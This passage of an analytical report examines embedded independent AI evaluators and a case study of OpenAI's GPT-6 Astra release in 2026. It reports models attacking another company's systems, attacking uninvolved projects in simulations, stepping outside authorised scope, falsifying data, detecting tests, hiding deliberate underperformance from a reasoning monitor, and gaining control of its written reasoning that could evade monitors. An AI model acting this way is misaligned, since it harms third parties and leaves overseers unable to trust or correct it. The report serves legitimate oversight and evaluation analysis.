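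Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also adopt the approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments without approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that if METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the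 content.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those at the lowest level, including the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), which announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what they will do:

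- Apollo Research will examine whether models might secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

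Embedded evaluation is valuable, but much of it is temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month placement for six people, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Evaluators cannot notice new checkpoints that appear after they leave. The assignments also focus on how models behave and how OpenAI monitors them. None is mainly meant to check whether earlier findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons still hold.

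The access is also narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

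Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because someone who cannot see ordinary staff discussions could easily fail to notice when engineers double a model's token limit.

By December 2026, Anthropic had one team with something close to the access Amodei had proposed, and OpenAI had begun more limited pilots. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a federal law.

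### Independence, cost and endless reopening

Embedded evaluators may become too close to the company they are supposed to check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

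He wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of the criticism by allowing publication without approval. A reviewer who can tell the public that a finding no longer holds has some influence even without legal power. But the terms do not remove friendships or stop Anthropic from ending a voluntary arrangement. A law could address Anthropic's freedom to end the arrangement. To address the friendships, a team with no ties to METR could occasionally repeat its work.

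OpenAI's pilots are more open to this criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers and chooses which staff they can interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support the point about interviews. However, Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

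A more practical worry is that reviewers may have too few people and too little time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell says that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Mother Jones reports that the outside investigators had only six days on site after the Hugging Face attack, and that they considered the judgement of the AI agents helping them significantly worse than that of human researchers.

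More money would help, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Keeping findings current is also a much smaller job than auditing everything a company does. Six people could reasonably watch a list of model versions, token limits, tools and access permissions, and call in a larger team when anything on the list changes.

The remaining objection is that a finding settles nothing if it can always be reopened. A developer may produce twenty checkpoints between May and June, more than any institute could review. If every change suspended the old finding, the developer might have to withdraw a product whenever its engineers improved a prompt.

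The reviewer needs to reopen a finding only when a change could affect its conclusion. A finding that a model has a dangerous capability can usually stand, and a finding that it lacks one can stand after a minor change if the margin was wide. A developer with twenty checkpoints needs a new finding only for the ones it intends to give to more people. While the reviewer reconsiders a finding, existing users can keep their access unless there is new evidence of danger, but the developer should not give access to anyone else.

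Small changes can still add up. Ten improvements that each lengthen the tasks a model can complete by 15% will together make those tasks about four times as long, which would use up a fourfold margin. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the one the reviewer tested, rather than with the previous version.

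## A test case: GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI publicly described GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities several times before and after it released the model, so outsiders can see what the company claimed at each stage and how good its evidence was.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI warns that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cyber | 0 |
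| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | 11 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | 21 |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | 25 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins the release, with the most advanced cyber features restricted | 27 |
| 28 September | AISI publishes its own report on the pre-release model | 52 |

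OpenAI made a definite claim 25 days after its warning and began the release only two days later. AISI's report came 25 days after that, although OpenAI had already summarised some of AISI's results in the system card.

### The warning

OpenAI's first conclusion, reached on the night of 6 August after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, was that Astra's early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level for cyber. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems (those with extra protection against attack) and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI did not claim that Astra could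 do either.

"Cannot rule out" means that the tests so far do not show the model to be below the threshold. This is a claim about the evidence, rather than an ability or inability claim. If later tests had placed Astra well below Critical, the August statement would still have been true when OpenAI made it.

Such a claim is perhaps too easy to defend, since it is true of any model that nobody has tested. Outsiders learn something from it only if the developer also explains what has changed. OpenAI explained that it had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level, and that Astra's results showed a significant advance in coding and cybersecurity. But it published no scores and did not identify the checkpoint or the test conditions. An outsider could not have judged the claim from this information, so it was not yet fit for a formal finding.

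OpenAI did not need a finding to take precautions, though. In the earlier invented example, restricting staff use of a safe model was a loss of 1, and unrestricted staff use of a dangerous model was a loss of 10. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. If the restrictions prevent all of the harm, they are worthwhile when:

10p > 1 − p

This is true whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the restrictions prevent only half the harm, p has to be above 1/6, or about 17%. A company can therefore reasonably restrict a model it thinks is probably safe.

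OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If OpenAI had waited for proof, staff might have spent another 25 days under the old controls using a model that turned out to be Critical. Only OpenAI could act on what it knew, since Executive Order 14409 did not let officials stop work inside a company.

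### Why OpenAI paused

The July attack on Hugging Face, rather than the August warning, explains much of what OpenAI paused that summer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, and added more monitoring partly because of that delay. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could safely resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week training pause was also a response to the attack, and covered some of Astra's training even though Astra had taken no part in the attack.

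The warning led to stricter rules for Astra. OpenAI had already required monitoring when it trained or evaluated its strongest models with tools, and from 7 August it monitored all of Astra's tool use. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. Monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still on hold.

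The case is therefore weak evidence that a developer will pause because of a capability warning alone. OpenAI had just learned that its models had broken into another company's systems, and it might have paused less without that discovery.

On 28 August, OpenAI resumed the large run for future versions of Astra after introducing new safety and security requirements. In its account of the restart, OpenAI does not mention asking anyone outside the company whether those requirements were sufficient, though an outsider could have tested them before the run resumed.

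### The designation

By 1 September OpenAI was making an ability claim, with much better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in browser software into attacks. OpenAI did not rely on this score, because Astra might have seen some of the flaws during training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then remembered a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled a set of 20 newer flaws. While working on these, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

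The most convincing tests used a widely used browser and operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, standard tools and a goal. They supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

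This shows that Astra can attack some well-protected software without human guidance. It is less certain that Astra meets OpenAI's definition, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. Irregular, the outside security firm, also tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol on a separate set of long simulated attacks.

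OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", or may have given the model different amounts of time. A reviewer should have asked for a definition. But there was little reason to wait for one before making the designation, since a mistaken designation would mainly have led to unnecessary safeguards.

The successful runs against the browser and the operating system took about 53 hours in total. OpenAI has not given their dates, but a prepared outside team with access on 8 August could plausibly have confirmed the ability by mid-August. The benefit would have been modest because OpenAI was already restricting the model, but much larger at a company that had decided to wait for more evidence before acting.

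The 1 September post also claimed that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, which was harder to judge. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features, which limited the harm a mistake could do. But the public had two days to review the headline results before launch, and OpenAI didn't publish the system card with the fuller evidence until launch day.

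### What outsiders could check before release

Some outside testers had seen more than the public, but OpenAI does not say when they got access, either in its announcements or in its descriptions of their work. On 7 August it wrote that it "will work with" government agencies and safety organisations, so at least part of that testing was probably still to come. It is also not public whether the government used its voluntary framework. If US agencies first got access on the day of the warning, they had at most 27 days before the release, compared with the order's maximum of 30.

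Apollo Research had access to a nearly final version of Astra for three days, and could see its reasoning at high volume for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the two highest effort settings, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41% and 51% of samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI released the model even though Apollo had, in effect, told it that the question of Astra's alignment was not ready for a finding.

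AISI also ran short of time. It found that Astra had become much better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which could help the model evade monitors. But AISI did not finish testing whether Astra could evade them while working as an agent.

OpenAI made two further claims about biology on the same day. It treated Astra as High because Astra scored above the cutoff on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy. Astra passed one of the three only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score from 63% to 90% against a cutoff of 80%. This is another "cannot rule out" claim, with no sign of when it will be settled. The cyber question took 25 days to settle and needed no laboratory work. For biology, OpenAI began preparing for models at this level in June 2025, and 15 months later it was still calling the classification precautionary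 and waiting for more laboratory studies.

The other claim, that Astra did not reach Critical in biology, was an inability claim. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four relevant tests, but OpenAI called the cutoffs preliminary and had just introduced three of the tests.

Astra can also hide that it is failing on purpose. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told it to give bad answers to questions about dangerous subjects and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this on its own, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

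Nothing suggests that Astra underperformed on purpose in the biology tests. Still, the experiment weakens every claim about what Astra can't do, because a model can fail a test deliberately. It doesn't weaken the cyber designation, since a model can't fake breaking into a browser when experts check the result.

### AISI's finding

AISI also tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its task without being asked. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra took malicious action against uninvolved software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Other AI models simulated the internet and everyone on it, so no real project was harmed.

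The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports higher figures, which AISI published on 28 September. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, the pre-release model carried out such an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance cannot explain the gap between 12% and 29.2%, because 60 in 499 implies a true rate between about 9% and 15%. AISI was already running follow-up experiments when OpenAI wrote the system card, so it may well have changed the scenarios or what it counted.

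These results bear on the claim about safeguards, not the capability claim, since everyone already agreed that Astra could attack software. OpenAI had described Astra as its most aligned model yet, partly because of a test in which OpenAI placed a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. The two tests therefore rank the models in opposite orders. One reason may be that a more capable model finishes more of the attacks it starts. Either test alone would have badly misled a reviewer about which model was safer.

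In AISI's tests, Astra often identified the environment as possibly simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it recognises that the environment is simulated, AISI's finding is much less alarming. The finding also describes the model without the product's filters and monitors. It was ready for review as a claim about behaviour in these simulations, but not as a prediction of what customers would see.

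*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement. The findings are also missing from *Safety overview* (2026), the summary OpenAI published on release day. The criticism is fair, although OpenAI did include the findings in the much longer system card. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to state more clearly that a test without failures does not show that a model is reliable everywhere, which would have been more useful at release six days earlier.

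Customers were already using Astra by then, so waiting for AISI's fuller report had a drawback. OpenAI could still have tightened the safeguards or withdrawn the model, but AISI could only publish its findings.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, and whether late review worked

On the day of AISI's report, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

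OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after AISI found it going out of scope in simulations, but held back GPT-6.1 after finding a scope problem itself. GPT-6.1 may have been considerably worse, and OpenAI also had several favourable tests of GPT-6 Astra to weigh against AISI's result. But if a new model must stay in scope at least as well as the last one, GPT-6 Astra passed on OpenAI's tests and failed on AISI's, so the decision would depend on whose tests were used.

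One can read these two months as a success for late review. OpenAI recognised a dangerous capability before release, restricted the most dangerous features and postponed other work to strengthen its safeguards. A month later it stopped a different model close to its launch date, at considerable commercial cost. On this reading, both decisions show that OpenAI did not treat testing as a formality.

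One can also read them as showing that late review worked only because OpenAI chose to act on it. OpenAI ran most of the decisive tests, decided when to announce the results and judged its own safeguards. The government's interventions in June had given it reason to expect trouble if it released a Critical model carelessly, but that pressure did not guarantee outside reviewers any time with the model.

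The second reading is more persuasive, mainly because of what happened when outsiders were unsure. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 because of its own doubts, but Apollo had no right to more testing time when it reported that three days were not enough to determine whether GPT-6 Astra was aligned.
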